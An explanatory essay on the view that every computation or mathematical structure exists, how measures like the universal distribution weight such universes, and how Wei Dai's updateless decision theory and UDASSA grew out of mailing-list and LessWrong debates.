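# Updateless decision-making when every computation is realized somewhere

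## The view that every computation exists

The all-computations view holds that every possible computation takes place somewhere. On this view, any universe that could run as a computer program exists, including universes with laws of nature different from ours and universes in which a given person chose differently. The broader mathematical-universe view holds that every mathematical structure exists. Physicists and computer scientists developed both ideas in the late 1990s, after philosophers had debated a closely related one.

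The thesis bears on decisions because it changes what a chooser can be uncertain about. People usually deal with a missing fact by estimating how likely each possibility is to be real. Someone who believes all the possibilities are real must instead decide how much weight to give each. She may still wonder which universe she lives in, but if many universes contain exact duplicates of her, even that question may have no single answer. In *ANNOUNCE*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (1998) invited readers to a mailing list on such questions, and ideas that began there contributed to updateless decision theory (UDT). In UDT, an agent bases its choice on the consequences across all the universes it cares about, including those its observations rule out.

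### Versions of the view

In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), the physicist Max Tegmark sorted candidates for a final physical theory by how many mathematical structures they treat as physically real: none, some or all. A mathematical structure is a collection of abstract elements with relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition. Experience rules out "none". "Some" is a popular answer, but Tegmark objects that it leaves an arbitrary selection unexplained. For example, a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and someone who answers "some" has to explain why a structure with that ratio should physically exist and one with a ratio of 1,996 should not. If every structure exists, there is no selection to explain.

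He calls the resulting collection the Level IV multiverse. Levels I to III contain regions of space too distant to see, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics. These all share the same fundamental equations, but the equations differ between universes at Level IV.

Tegmark (2007) later gave a second argument in *The Mathematical Universe*. It starts from a premise that many physicists accept, that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it could not rely on words like "particle", whose meaning humans supply. Without such words, the description contains only abstract elements and their relations, which together form a mathematical structure. Since two structures that match in every relation are the same structure,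 Tegmark concludes that the world *is* a mathematical structure.

That last step is the weak one. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a review of Tegmark's book, agrees that an independent reality must have a wholly objective description, and that the physical world therefore instantiates some structure, but distinguishes this from the claim that the world is a structure. If physical worlds merely instantiate structures, then every structure could exist mathematically while only a few were instantiated by a physical world.

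*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), describes a Great Programmer who writes one program that runs every computable universe on a big computer. "Computable" here means that time advances in discrete steps and that a finite string of symbols can describe the state of the universe at each step. Schmidhuber prefers this picture because it has a shorter description. A program that lists all programs and runs them is very short, but a program for one particular universe is usually long, because there are too few short programs for every universe to have one. Over Schmidhuber's alphabet of three symbols, fewer than one string in 59,049 has a program that saves more than ten symbols. Similarly, a few lines of code can print all the whole numbers in turn, but a typical number with a million digits needs about a million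 digits of code.

Tegmark makes the same point in *Shut up and calculate* (2007), which compares the extra information that describes our universe to a telephone number within the multiverse. The argument has force only for someone who judges a theory's simplicity by how many symbols it needs to specify reality, rather than by how many universes it includes.

The philosopher David Lewis defended modal realism, the claim that every way a world could be is the way some concrete world is, and that all these worlds are as real as ours. He argued that we should believe in them because they are useful for explaining possibility and necessity in terms of what exists.

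The mathematical and computational versions overlap. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, observes that a program can list the theorems of every set of axioms, while number theory can encode every computation, so each version in a sense contains the other. They differ over structures that no program can define, especially those that involve the full continuum of real numbers. Tegmark's 2007 paper explores a restriction to structures whose relations a program can always compute in finite time. He acknowledges that this has a serious drawback, because virtually every successful theory in physics uses real numbers. Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, leaves open whether uncomputable structures are well defined, and describes the idea that a physical system is a structure as one he explored "controversially".

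### Running every program on one machine

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine. Given a suitable description of another machine and that machine's input, it produces the same output. An ordinary laptop could do this too if its memory never ran out. Programs for a universal machine are finite strings of symbols, so one can list them all as A1, A2, A3 and so on, shortest first and alphabetically within each length.

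Dovetailing runs every program on the list by interleaving their steps. Running the programs one after another would fail, because the machine would never get past the first one that doesn't stop, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell in advance which programs never stop. In Schmidhuber's schedule, A1 executes one instruction at every second step of the machine (1, 3, 5 and so on). A2 takes every second step of those left over (2, 6, 10), A3 takes every second step of what then remains (4, 12, 20), and A4 follows the same pattern (8, 24, 40).

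The machine takes a long time to reach programs far down the list. It does not execute the first instruction of A20 until step 524,288. But the delay is always finite, and the machine returns to each program infinitely often, so it eventually executes every instruction of every program. Creatures inside one of the universes would notice no interruption, because their clocks and brains advance only when their program does.

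All this shows that one machine with unlimited time and memory could run every computation, but it gives no reason to think that such a machine exists. Tegmark answers that no such machine is needed. On his view, a computation defines a universe by specifying the relations in it, whether or not anything runs the computation.

The dovetailing program is one of the programs it runs. Some of the universes it runs will therefore contain another Great Programmer with another big computer, and Schmidhuber notes that this chain never ends. Every computation therefore occurs infinitely many times, which makes it hard to base decisions on counting occurrences.

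### Why counting fails and what a measure does

Suppose an action does good in infinitely many universes and harm in infinitely many others. If we list each group in order and match each good universe with the next bad one, the two groups appear equal in size. If we instead match each good universe with the next two bad ones, the bad ones appear twice as numerous. Both methods include every universe. The proportion of good universes also depends on how we order them. It is one half if the list alternates good and bad, but two thirds if the same universes are listed with two good ones for every bad one.

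Equal weights do not work either. In a 1998 paper, Tegmark proposed that all mathematical structures start with equal statistical weight, and Schmidhuber objected that this is impossible with infinitely many structures. The weights must sum to one, but infinitely many equal weights sum to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero, so some structures must have more weight than others.

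A measure is an assignment of such weights. For a list of universes, give each one a positive number so that all the numbers together add up to at most one: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on will do. To evaluate an action, multiply what it achieves in each universe by that universe's weight and add up the results. As long as there is a limit to how much can be at stake in any single universe, the sum is finite, and any two actions become comparable. (If the stakes may grow faster than the weights shrink, the sum can run off to infinity and the trouble returns.)

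Suppose one action does one unit of good in each odd-numbered universe, and another does the same in each even-numbered universe. Both actions have infinitely many beneficiaries, so counting beneficiaries cannot rank them. With the weights above, the first action scores 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is 2/3, and the second scores 1/3. If each pair of universes had been listed in the opposite order (second, first, fourth, third, and so on), the scores would have been swapped. A measure makes comparison possible, but the result depends on how the weights were chosen.

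The method also requires structures that can be listed. Computable structures can be, at least in principle, because there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. Structures that involve arbitrary real numbers are too numerous to list, and no assignment can give each of them a positive weight and keep the total finite. Brian Tomasik writes on his website Reducing Suffering that weighing all mathematical structures looks hopeless unless one restricts them to something like computable strings. The all-computations view therefore has a practical advantage for anyone who wants to make decisions with it.

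### The universal distribution

The usual proposal is to base a program's weight on its length in bits. One first fixes a single universal Turing machine, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) calls the reference machine, and writes all programs in binary for that machine. The universal distribution gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 3-bit program weighs 1/8, which is 128 times the 1/1024 weight of a 10-bit program.

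Each program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit that the machine reads, so a particular 3-bit program has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. For the weights to have a finite total, no program may be the beginning of another. Without that rule, the weights of the eight 3-bit strings would add up to 1, those of the 1,024 10-bit strings would add up to another 1, and so on for every length. If 101 is a program, then no other program can start with 101, so every coin sequence that starts with 101 belongs to that program alone. These make up one eighth of all possible sequences. Because no sequence belongs to two programs, the weights add up to at most 1. The total may be less than 1 because some sequences never produce a program that finishes.

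Several programs can produce the same universe, and its weight is then the sum of theirs:

weight of x = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x

If the 3-bit and the 5-bit program computed the same universe, that universe would weigh 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in the 1960s as a method of prediction, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives a version of the formula that sums over every output beginning with the data seen so far. The shortest program dominates the sum, up to a constant factor. Universes with short laws and short starting conditions therefore have most of the weight. Schmidhuber argues from this that our universe, which has been orderly so far, probably runs on a short program and will stay orderly.

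The weights in the universal distribution can't be computed exactly. A computer can only approximate them from below, by running programs and waiting to see what they output. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this difficulty to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a chance of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

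The weights also depend on the reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) includes the standard result that the weights from two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, though this factor can be large enough to reverse a decision. Schmidhuber came to favour a rival weighting, the "speed prior", which gives less weight to universes that take longer to compute.

### Measure, probability and updating

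A measure obeys much of the arithmetic of probability, but its numbers mean something different. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent is uncertain whether it will rain. On the all-computations view, both histories take place, and a universe with a weight of 1/32 certainly exists. The weight fixes how much that universe counts, though there is disagreement about what it counts for. Schmidhuber treats the weight as the prior chance of finding oneself in a given universe, which brings probability back as uncertainty about one's own location. Tomasik treats it as how much people care about the universe, with no further fact behind it. One can also use the universal distribution without believing that the universes exist, since the definition in *Realism about the external world* does not require any machine to actually perform the computations.

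An agent that updates rules out universes that conflict with its observations. Suppose three universes, A, B and C, have programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and so starting weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. The agent sees a blue sky in A and a red one in B and C. On seeing red, the updating agent cuts A's weight to zero and rescales the others to sum to one, giving B 32/33 and C 1/33. An agent that does not update keeps the original weights and chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do under a red sky and under a blue one. The two agents often act alike, because multiplying all the surviving weights by the same factor cannot change which option is best. They act differently when a choice under a red sky has effects in A. Suppose the agent can give up one unit on seeing red in B and in C, and in A somebody who can predict its behaviour gives it one unit if it would do so. The updating agent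 refuses, because it gives A no weight and counts only the loss. The other agent agrees, because it weighs a gain of 128/1024 in A against a loss of 33/1024 in B and C.

### The complaint that nothing could test it

The main objection to this view is that no observation seems able to test it, because the other universes have no contact with ours. *The sounds of science* (2024) concludes that the Level IV multiverse may be a source of inspiration but is "far removed from normal science".

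Tegmark replies that only some of a theory's predictions need to be testable. Nobody can observe the inside of a black hole and report back, but physicists take general relativity's description of it seriously because the theory has succeeded elsewhere. He argues that the mathematical universe hypothesis predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature, and that our universe is fairly typical among those that contain observers like us.

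The first prediction does little to test the view, since a physicist who regards mathematics as just a good tool also expects to find more regularities. The second is more substantive. In 1998 Tegmark accepted that if structures with any number of dimensions exist, three-dimensional space is far from typical, and that this would refute his theory unless observers could not exist in spaces with other numbers of dimensions. He argued that they could not, partly because atoms would be unstable in higher dimensions. But "typical" has no meaning without a measure, and Tegmark acknowledges that nobody knows how to define one even for the less extravagant multiverses of cosmology. Until the measure is fixed, a defender can choose one after seeing the data and make almost any universe look typical.

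Schmidhuber's speed prior has a bolder implication, which is that events that look random, such as the moment at which a neutron decays, follow a hidden rule that is short and fast to compute. Failing to find such a rule would not refute the prior, because there is no known limit on how long the search might take, and Schmidhuber concedes that this makes falsification a problem. Even if physicists found the rule, they would learn about the program behind our own universe but not whether any other programs run.

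Tomasik quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who argued that people inside a universe cannot tell whether it exists, since their observations would be the same either way. Minsky inferred that the word "exist" probably means nothing when applied to whole universes. A critic can accept his premise and infer instead that nobody could ever have evidence that all the programs run rather than just one.

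## A coin bet without probabilities: the origin of updateless decision theory

A person who believes in other universes still has to make choices, even if nobody can test whether those universes exist. She could work out which universe she is probably in and act on the answer. In *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), a message to his mailing list, Dai suggested that she could choose without working that out.

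Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is an observer of a certain kind. It usually treats the reasoner as a random draw from some group of observers, called the reference class. The conclusion depends on the group, so someone who counts herself among all humans may reach a different answer than if she counted herself among all conscious beings. Dai thought this choice was a serious problem, and he wanted a way to use a theory of all universes without choosing a reference class.

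His example is an oracle, a machine without consciousness that answers questions to further some goal, such as social welfare. Most proposals for the reference class exclude such a machine, so it cannot treat itself as a random draw from the class. Instead, it simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it estimates what would happen across all the worlds if all those instances gave that answer. Then it gives the answer with the best result.

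A person can do the same when somebody offers her a bet on a coin that has already landed out of her sight. In some worlds the coin shows heads and in others tails, and she has instances in both kinds of world that cannot tell which kind they are in. She asks what happens if all her instances accept the bet and what happens if they all refuse, without needing to ask how probable heads is.

### The return of measure

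Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, replied the next day that Dai had introduced measure himself, since the oracle looks for instances with "significant measure". The bettor needs measure too. Suppose the bet pays three dollars on heads and costs two on tails. If the two kinds of world have equal measure, the measure-weighted payoff of accepting is 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2, a gain of 50 cents, so she should accept. If the tails-worlds have twice the measure of the heads-worlds, the payoff is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2, a loss of about 33 cents, so she should refuse. Mallah divided the measure of one kind of observation by the total measure and called the result an "effective" probability, because it functions roughly as a probability in a decision.

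He granted that deciding is different from finding out, and that a utility function may consider thoughts the reference class leaves out. But he thought any reasonable goal would concern conscious thoughts, so the bettor would still have to identify and measure those thoughts in a mathematical model of the world.

Dai disputed the claim about goals but not the arithmetic. He wrote that one can care about any property of the whole structure of computation, and that a goal that ignores consciousness, or treats thoughts in a simulated world differently from those in an unsimulated one, is neither contradictory nor self-defeating. Mallah had also worried that the oracle's simulations might be good enough to contain conscious thoughts, so that asking whether to buy one can of vegetables or two could create a peculiar multiverse. Dai replied that the oracle's builders could have it ignore those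 thoughts, and that nobody could fault this value judgement on purely objective grounds. He also argued that anthropic reasoning cannot be separated from a theory of decisions, because nothing constrains a belief that never affects an action.

Mallah was right about the fractions. For an ordinary coin bet, the procedure gives the same advice as assigning a probability of one half, and changes only what the bettor takes the half to describe. The advice can differ when the coin also determines how many observers there are. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later raised such a case about the theory that grew out of this post. If the coin lands tails, one person wakes in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of her wakes in a red room and an enormous number wake in green ones. Suppose she wakes and sees red. If she treats herself as a random draw from the copies in her world, she concludes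 that the coin almost certainly landed tails, because on heads she would almost certainly have seen green. Under the oracle's procedure, if the worlds have equal measure, she should bet as if tails had a probability of one half, because exactly one instance in each world bets from a red room.

### From prediction to choice

Dai had started the mailing list, the everything-list, on 15 January 1998. In his announcement he offered three papers as a basis for discussion: those by Schmidhuber and Tegmark on the collection of all universes, and one by Nick Bostrom on the doomsday argument, which uses one's own place in the order of human births to estimate how long humanity will last. The topics he suggested included questions about what to believe, such as what the set of all possible universes is, what prior to hold about which one we are in, why the future seems more random than the past, and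 how to predict the future.

*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, an online chronology, lists a thread by Dai entitled "probability and decision theory", dated two months after the announcement. In 1999 he proposed what became UDASSA, which he later rejected. Under UDASSA, an agent reasons as if it were a randomly drawn observer-moment. In *decision theory papers* (2002), he asked who else on the list was interested in decision theory under the all-universes hypothesis and recommended two papers. In one, David Deutsch argued that the practical consequences of quantum probabilities follow from the rest of quantum theory together with the non-probabilistic part of decision theory. In the other, Barton Lipman modelled agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know.

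Lipman's idea went into a "framework for multiverse decision theory" that Dai posted in August 2002. Dai needed it because an agent that knew every logical truth about a multiverse of all consistent universes would have nothing left to decide. The framework tests one strategy, a, by asking whether the agent would do better to switch to some other strategy, a′. It scores each alternative with this formula:

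expected utility of a′ = sum over s, m and c of P(s) × Pm(m) × Pc(c) × u(s′, m′)

- s is a full description of the multiverse, including the history of every universe. Exactly one such description is true, and P(s) is the agent's probability that it is this one, on the assumption that every observer-moment she might be chooses a.
- m is an observer-moment that she might be if s is true, and Pm(m) is the probability that she is that one.
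- c is a rule about consequences. It gives the description s′ that would be true if m alone switched to a′, along with the observer-moment m′ that corresponds to m in it. Pc(c) is the probability that this rule is the correct one.
- u(s′, m′) is the utility of s′ being true for someone who is m′.

If no alternative scores higher than a itself, then a is an equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Dai borrowed the concept because the observer-moments an agent might be can have different utility functions, which makes them more like several players than one.

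The 2002 equilibrium test was a step away from the oracle. In one example, two instances of an agent are in separate rooms, each with two buttons. Each instance wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Pressing button 1 passes the test because an instance that switches alone drops from $100 to zero. Pressing button 2 also passes, so the test doesn't determine which button to press. The oracle compares "all press 1" with "all press 2" and takes the $200. When Dai developed UDT, he dropped the equilibrium test and went back to asking what follows from the agent's choice wherever it occurs.

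Another remark in the 2002 message proved more durable: Dai concluded that nobody can say what Pm should be without also saying what u should be. The formula multiplies the two, so raising one and lowering the other in proportion changes no choice. An agent who gives probability 1/2 to being a certain observer-moment and values its outcome at 8 will act just like one who gives it 1/4 and values the outcome at 16. If he was right, behaviour alone cannot show how much of a weight is belief and how much is preference.

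In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (2006), he removed the probabilities altogether. The message asks whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, and approaches the question through a decision-maker who is part of a mathematical structure. Ideally, Dai suggested, she would take five steps:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to her current observer-moment.
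2. Identify the structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those she cares about.
4. For each option, deduce its consequences in each structure she cares about.
5. Take the option whose consequences she prefers overall.

Nothing in the list depends on which structures are physical. She might try to care only about the physical ones at step 3, but Dai doubted she could tell which of the structures containing her were physical. Even if she could, he saw no reason why she *must not* care about the rest. That makes it permissible to care about merely mathematical people, but someone who thinks such people feel nothing can still choose not to care about them.

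Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, objected that nobody can identify her own structure from the inside, and that infinitely many structures would contain her anyway. The second objection is serious for step 5 because, with infinitely many structures and no weights, she is again comparing one infinite total with another.

Brent Meeker suspected a hidden dualism, in which the agent is a structure and also stands outside it, caring and deciding. Dai replied that he is simply a structure that cares and decides, and that it may seem otherwise because he can't deduce his own decisions in advance. An agent can learn what it will decide only by making the decision, because if there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, someone could build an AI that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite.

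### The theory of 2009

By 2009 Dai was writing on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. Yudkowsky had described a "timeless decision theory" there, but had not published it in full. It was meant for problems in which somebody predicts the agent's choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. The result became known as updateless decision theory, and its first version is now called UDT1.

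The post considers the problem from the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The problem is to work out what follows from returning Y rather than something else. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and someone who knows the rest of that program can trace the effects of Y through its later steps. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain a routine whose output is logically tied to S's output. Such a routine could be a rewritten version of S that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of that output.

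A physical universe, on this approach, is a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to needs preferences over all the candidates. Its designer therefore supplies a list of programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ that it cares about, and a utility function U over lists of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is everything that happens when P1 runs, E2 everything that happens when P2 runs, and so on. The designer also supplies a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how each possible output would affect those histories. Tyrrell McAllister states the calculation compactly in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*:

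EU(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one complete list of histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y given input X. The algorithm computes this sum for every possible output and returns the one with the highest sum.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the probabilities in M handle logical uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about how the programs will run. The measure is part of U. If what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in the others, U becomes a weighted sum, with a fixed weight w for each program and a utility u for its history:

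U(E) = w1 × u(E1) + w2 × u(E2) + w3 × u(E3) + …

The weights could come from the universal distribution, but the theory doesn't require it. The general form also allows preferences that no weighted sum can express. For instance, an agent might want a certain poem to exist in at least one universe and place no value on a second copy elsewhere.

The algorithm never updates its weights. When it receives X, it can ignore any program that never calls it with X and does not otherwise depend on its output, because that program contributes the same amount to the total whatever the algorithm returns. Dai used an urn example to show that this reproduces ordinary learning where ordinary learning is appropriate. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the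 colour that appears. The agent cares about its average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

The best rule is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. A Bayesian, who revises her probabilities after each draw, would state the same numbers. The two agree because a prediction made after two red balls affects the score only in runs that began with two red balls, so keeping the other runs in the calculation doesn't change the best prediction.

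### Counterfactual mugging

The results differ when a response has effects in a universe where the agent observes something else, as in the case of the red and blue skies. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), published five months before Dai's post. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you 10,000 dollars only if it predicts that you would have paid when asked. Omega tells you all this and asks for the 100 dollars.

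*Towards a New Decision Theory* turns the case into a short program, in which the agent starts with 100 dollars and Omega asks for payment on heads. Dai gives each outcome a weight of one half. With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows.

| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads drops the tails column, compares paying 0 with paying 100, and refuses to pay. UDT1 keeps both columns and pays. With equal weights, paying is better even if Omega is not a very good predictor, as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

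The weights matter more. Since the prize is 100 times the payment, the agent should pay unless the heads-universe has over 100 times the weight of the tails-universe. Under the universal distribution, counting only the shortest program for each universe, the agent should pay if the tails-universe takes up to six more bits to specify than the heads-universe (a factor of 64) and refuse if it takes seven more (a factor of 128).

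The argument against paying is that the coin has already landed, so handing over the money brings no benefit that anyone will ever see. Nesov strengthened this argument in a postscript by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming measure of quantum branches, so there is no sizeable branch in which a luckier version of you collects the prize. The one-half weights then describe only what you would have believed before the toss. Gary Drescher, who had discussed a similar case in his book *Good and Real*, thought that the agent should pay in either case, but that payment is easier to justify with a quantum coin, because the original probabilities then correspond to a real distribution of outcomes. The all-computations view extends this justification to deterministic coins. If every program runs, then one of them contains a universe in which the coin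 lands the other way and somebody receives the 10,000 dollars, and the only question left for the agent is how much weight that universe carries.

The same abundance of universes makes it harder to justify paying Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post introduced No-mega, which gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Paying earns an average of 4,950 dollars more than refusing in Omega's universes but loses 10,000 dollars in No-mega's, so it is the better policy only if Omega's universes have at least slightly more than twice the weight of No-mega's. One reply was that Omega has appeared, while No-mega is only a possibility. But another commenter pointed out that an updateless agent can't use this observation to discard No-mega's universes. Any reason to favor Omega's universes must already be in the agent's original weights, and on the all-computations view predictors of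 both kinds exist somewhere.

Dai later described what an agent gives up by refusing to update. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records that he wrote in November 2009 about axioms by Paolo Ghirardato that hold exactly when an agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Counterfactual mugging violates one of them. An updateless agent therefore has to reject a principle that looks reasonable in everyday decisions, where following it does no harm.

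### Choosing a whole policy

UDT1 receives its input first and then looks for the best output. Dai had assumed this would amount to finding the best policy, because the algorithm accounts for its other instances. In February 2010 he published a counterexample in which Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each wins ten dollars if they choose differently.

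Copy 1 has to estimate what its choice of A implies about copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so the copies always match and win nothing. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B look equally good to copy 1, which may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they again win nothing.

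The corrected version, UDT1.1, compares complete policies and picks one, which it can do before receiving any input. There are four policies here: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. Either of the last two wins the money. Both copies run the same code and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same policy, and each then makes the choice that policy assigns to its number. In McAllister's notation, the algorithm estimates M(f, E), the probability of the histories E if it implements the policy f, and picks the f with the highest expected utility.

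Some readers doubted that the correction was necessary. One argued that a UDT1 agent would succeed if its designer gave it a mathematical intuition that linked choosing A on input 1 with choosing B on input 2. Another called this cheating, since the designer would have to solve the problem and build in the answer. UDT1.1 does not need that help, but it has far more to search, since two options and 30 possible inputs give over a billion policies. *UDT1.01* (2024), a later series of posts, revisits the difference between the two versions and examines which environments let an agent choose its actions one at a time without losing anything.

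The correction also assumes that the agents share the same code and preferences. Dai suspected that reasoning about logical connections would not be enough to produce a fair outcome between agents that differ, since it had already failed for one agent and its copy.

### Every mathematical structure as the default

The last example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is Tegmark's Level IV multiverse of all mathematical structures. Here the agent needs preferences over all of mathematics, and Dai suggests a utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. Such an agent would try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

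Preferences over sentences avoid part of the problem with weights. There are too many structures to list, but we can list the sentences because each is a finite string of symbols. However, most structures have no description of their own, so the agent can care about them only in groups.

Dai proposed making this multiverse the default setting for any general decision theory for two reasons: we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and even if they do not, we may have preferences about them directly. Neither reason requires believing in Level IV. An agent built for all structures can still give zero weight to everything outside one universe, but it could not express concern for other universes if it were built for only one.

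The wider setting makes two unsolved problems as hard as they can be, as Dai acknowledged. The agent would need a method for handling logical uncertainty in every area of mathematics, and its designers would need to turn vague human wishes into exact preferences over abstract structures. A person in the coin bet knows well enough what she wants from an extra three dollars, but it is much less clear what she wants from a structure with nothing like money, people or time in it.

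### What each debate contributed

Four of the ten entries in Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) concern agents who may have many instances: the Sleeping Beauty problem, uncertainty in general about who or where one is, how to decide if all possible worlds exist, and quantum immortality. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two wakings. Each time she wakes, they ask her how probable heads is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums up Dai's approach to such cases as "You're all your copies at once," meaning that one acts as if there were no fact about which day it is until one learns the day.

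This is the oldest part of the theory. Dai recalled that he wrote the first post linked from the list in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was thinking about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. In his 2001 coin-bet message, he already proposed evaluating a choice across all one's instances at once, without asking which of them one is.

Two more entries, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, come from ordinary decision theory and need only one universe. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists no title by Dai mentioning either problem before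 April 2009, by which time he had begun writing on LessWrong. The 2001 oracle looked only for instances of itself, while the 2009 theory also covers a predictor running a different program that tracks the agent's output, which is how it takes Omega's forecast into account. Dai credited Nesov with both counterfactual mugging and the idea of solving it without updating.

The Prisoner's Dilemma remained in dispute. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined two people who each build an AI, and the two AIs play the game once with their source code hidden. He thought each builder should make the AI defect, because the builders' decisions are independent. Another commenter answered that the decisions are closely dependent, since both builders are trying to work out the same smart thing to do.

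The remaining four entries are about what an agent can know and what its goals refer to. One is how an agent can make reasonable decisions about unproved mathematical statements, and another is what decisions and their consequences are. A third is how to avoid assuming that our universe is computable, which helps explain why Dai chose all mathematical structures as his default instead of the narrower set of computations. The last is how something like AIXI could care about the outside world and not just its own sensory inputs. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that uses the universal distribution to predict its inputs. When Schmidhuber replied to the coin-bet message in 2001, he said it reminded him of Hutter's work.

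A reader of the 2012 list objected that quantum immortality did not belong on it, because older decision theories give the same advice as UDT once an agent has settled how much it values each quantum branch. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood how the quantum state of the world could depend on a decision. He had considered the idea that this state is fixed, and that a person who makes a decision chooses which branch her consciousness continues into.

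## The copied prisoner: counting copies or weighing outcomes

Under UDT, an agent chooses for all its instances at once. In an earlier approach, now called UDASSA, Dai tried to work out which instance an agent should expect to be. He gave it up partly because of a thought experiment about a prisoner whom a scientist may copy 90 times.

### How UDASSA works

The theory grew out of a question about copied minds. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, imagined two computers that independently run the same AI program with the same inputs, and assumed that together they produce twice as much conscious experience as one. He then supposed that the second computer instead only copies the first one's state after every operation. This copying adds no experience if experience comes from computation, but doubles it if experience comes from information, because two copies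 of the AI's state exist.

Dai leaned towards information, because nobody had a formal definition of when a physical system carries out a given computation. Mallah replied in *The implementation problem* (1999) that nobody could define when a physical system contains the right information either. On 21 January, in a message that *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists as the apparent origin of UDASSA, Dai proposed a theory that needs no such definition. It relies instead on the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the experience.

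UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". An observer-moment is a stretch of one observer's consciousness too brief for any perceptible change. *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, explains that one could in principle scan the observer's brain at that moment and encode the scan as a string of bits. The universal distribution gives the string a weight. The absolute self-selection assumption is that this weight is how likely you are to find yourself having that experience.

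Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, set out his own version in *Summary of UDASSA*. He suspected that experiences like ours get most of their weight from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. If specifying the universe takes 1,000 bits and locating one brain in it takes another 400, the whole program has 1,400 bits, while a program that contains the brain scan itself might need billions.

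Finney summed up the theory as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and admitted that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. He therefore considered only objects similar to us in nature and complexity, which brings back something like a reference class. The wiki page instead lets the number 3 keep its high weight, because a utility function can ignore it.

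Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached the same idea independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) and credited Dai when he learned of the earlier work. He observed that the usual method is to weigh universes by their simplicity and then use a separate rule for the observers inside each one. He instead applied the simplicity weighting directly to experiences. A commenter asked whether we should then see ten heads in a row more often than once in 1,024 tries, since "ten heads" is easier to describe than an irregular sequence. The effect is smaller than it looks, because a program that has already produced a long irregular history needs extra instructions to switch to a run of heads.

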